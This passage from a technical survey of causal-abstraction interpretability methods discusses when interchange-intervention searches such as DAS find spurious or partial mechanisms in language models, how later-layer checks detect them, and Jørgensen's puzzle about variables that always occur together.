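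DAS used the planted pathways when they were available. In a task about "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on them, as long as the pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. In GPT-2, an additional penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

Distance from the natural activations at the place of the swap was a poor warning sign of wrong-mechanism successes, although one would expect these to lie further away than genuine ones. Liu and Chen scored distance measures by how often they ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no more than 0.62 on any task.

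Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restrict every later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's decision disappears. This scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

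In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful swaps. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on a grammar task, but only for a version of DAS that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the variable. These figures suggest that ordinary searches don't rely heavily on pathways that the check can detect. They are weaker evidence about the case that Makelov and colleagues describe, where the MLP sends an unusual signal along a direction that later heads normally read, because the later neurons might well stay within their usual ranges.

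### Variables that hold for only some inputs

A swap can also fail systematically on one kind of input. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which a proposed variable works. They connect two inputs if swapping the cell in either direction gives the predicted answer, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

When H1 alone is the cell for B1, the largest fully connected group is the 12 inputs whose first pair is not (0, 1). H1 passes every swap among them. The other four inputs also form a connected group, but even a cell with no effect would pass those swaps. The two values in their first pair always differ, so a swap among them should never change the answer.

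Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small to evaluate the formula "(p and q) or r" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. But "p and q" was false for almost all the inputs in the well-connected group, and the answer is then just the value of r. The place therefore held r rather than the answer. They recovered the whole formula step by step by adding "p and q" as a new variable and repeating the procedure. The remaining group is also less informative than its high IIA suggests, because the answer is always "true" when "p and q" is true.

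In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then answered a question about one of them. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, and the variable worked mainly for the first three positions and the last. A rule based on position alone selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier using SAE features raised this to 98%. These scores are more informative because the group contains four positions and most swaps should change the answer.

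The third test used a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B meant to represent the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14% overall but about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Those swaps should change nothing because the language is the same, so the high scores don't show that the subspace carries the language. Swaps between cities with different languages do test this, and they mostly failed.

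The position variable has a value for every question, but the network seems to use it for only some of them, so the variable does not fully describe how the network does the task. A researcher can limit the description to those questions or add another variable for the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Pîslar and colleagues, explores using several simple high-level models together, each for the inputs it fits.

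Two models that each work on their own inputs may fail when combined. In the equality network, H1 could represent B1 on the 12 inputs, and H2 could represent it on the other four. But if we copy H2 from an input that begins (1, 0) into one that begins (0, 1), both units are inactive and the network treats a differing pair as equal. Only the combined cell {H1, H2} works for every swap between the two groups.

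### Jørgensen's puzzle

The definition of causal abstraction can also fail to separate two quantities that always occur together. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post by Jørgensen, gives a minimal example. A system has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate unit X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no influence on the output. The only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 always have the same value.

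The proposed high-level model is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3. Jørgensen assigns Y2 to X3 and Y3 to the output, but assigns Y1 to X2, the input that has no effect. This alignment satisfies the definition of causal abstraction. For example, setting X3 to 1 on the input (0, 0) makes the output 1, just as setting Y2 to 1 in the chain makes Y3 1. Yet the alignment makes X2 look like a cause of the output. If the input (1, 0) were allowed, the chain would predict an output of 0, but the system would output 1.

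Changing X2 by itself would reveal the mistake, but it would create a combination that no permitted input contains, and Jørgensen's version of the test allows interventions only on the intermediate unit. Researchers need unnatural states to separate quantities that always occur together, but those states can activate pathways that the system never normally uses.

One commenter on the post replied that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs, because for any successful abstraction one can construct another system that behaves identically on the original inputs but differently on one new input. Jørgensen agreed, but said the puzzle is that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the two permitted inputs.

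Another commenter suggested attaching the condition "X1 equals X2" to the explanation, since explanations that cover only typical inputs can still be useful. Jørgensen answered that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation good. That answer seems right if the aim is to know which input matters. For someone who only wants to predict the output on those two inputs, X2 works just as well.

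### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

New inputs can distinguish between explanations that swaps on the old inputs could not. Suppose a researcher has seen only the 12 inputs on which H1 alone works, and uses H1 to predict the network's answers on the other four. H1 is inactive on all four, so she takes the first pair to be equal and gets every answer wrong. If she used {H1, H2} and took the pair to be equal only when both were inactive, she would get all four right.

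Some evidence suggests that variables found in language models carry over to new inputs. Wu and colleagues report an IIA of around 85% for Alpaca, even in demanding tests on unfamiliar kinds of input. Huang and colleagues (2025) went further by using located variables to predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, rather than just repeating the swaps. Li and colleagues' classifiers provide weaker evidence, because their new inputs came from the same kinds of prompt as the old ones.

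A prediction can fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable from the start, as with H1, or because the network uses the right variable on familiar inputs and a different method on new ones. Running the swaps again on the new inputs can help tell these causes apart. If the variable no longer has its predicted effect there, but simpler rivals such as H1 and X2 have been ruled out on the old inputs, a change of method becomes the more likely explanation.
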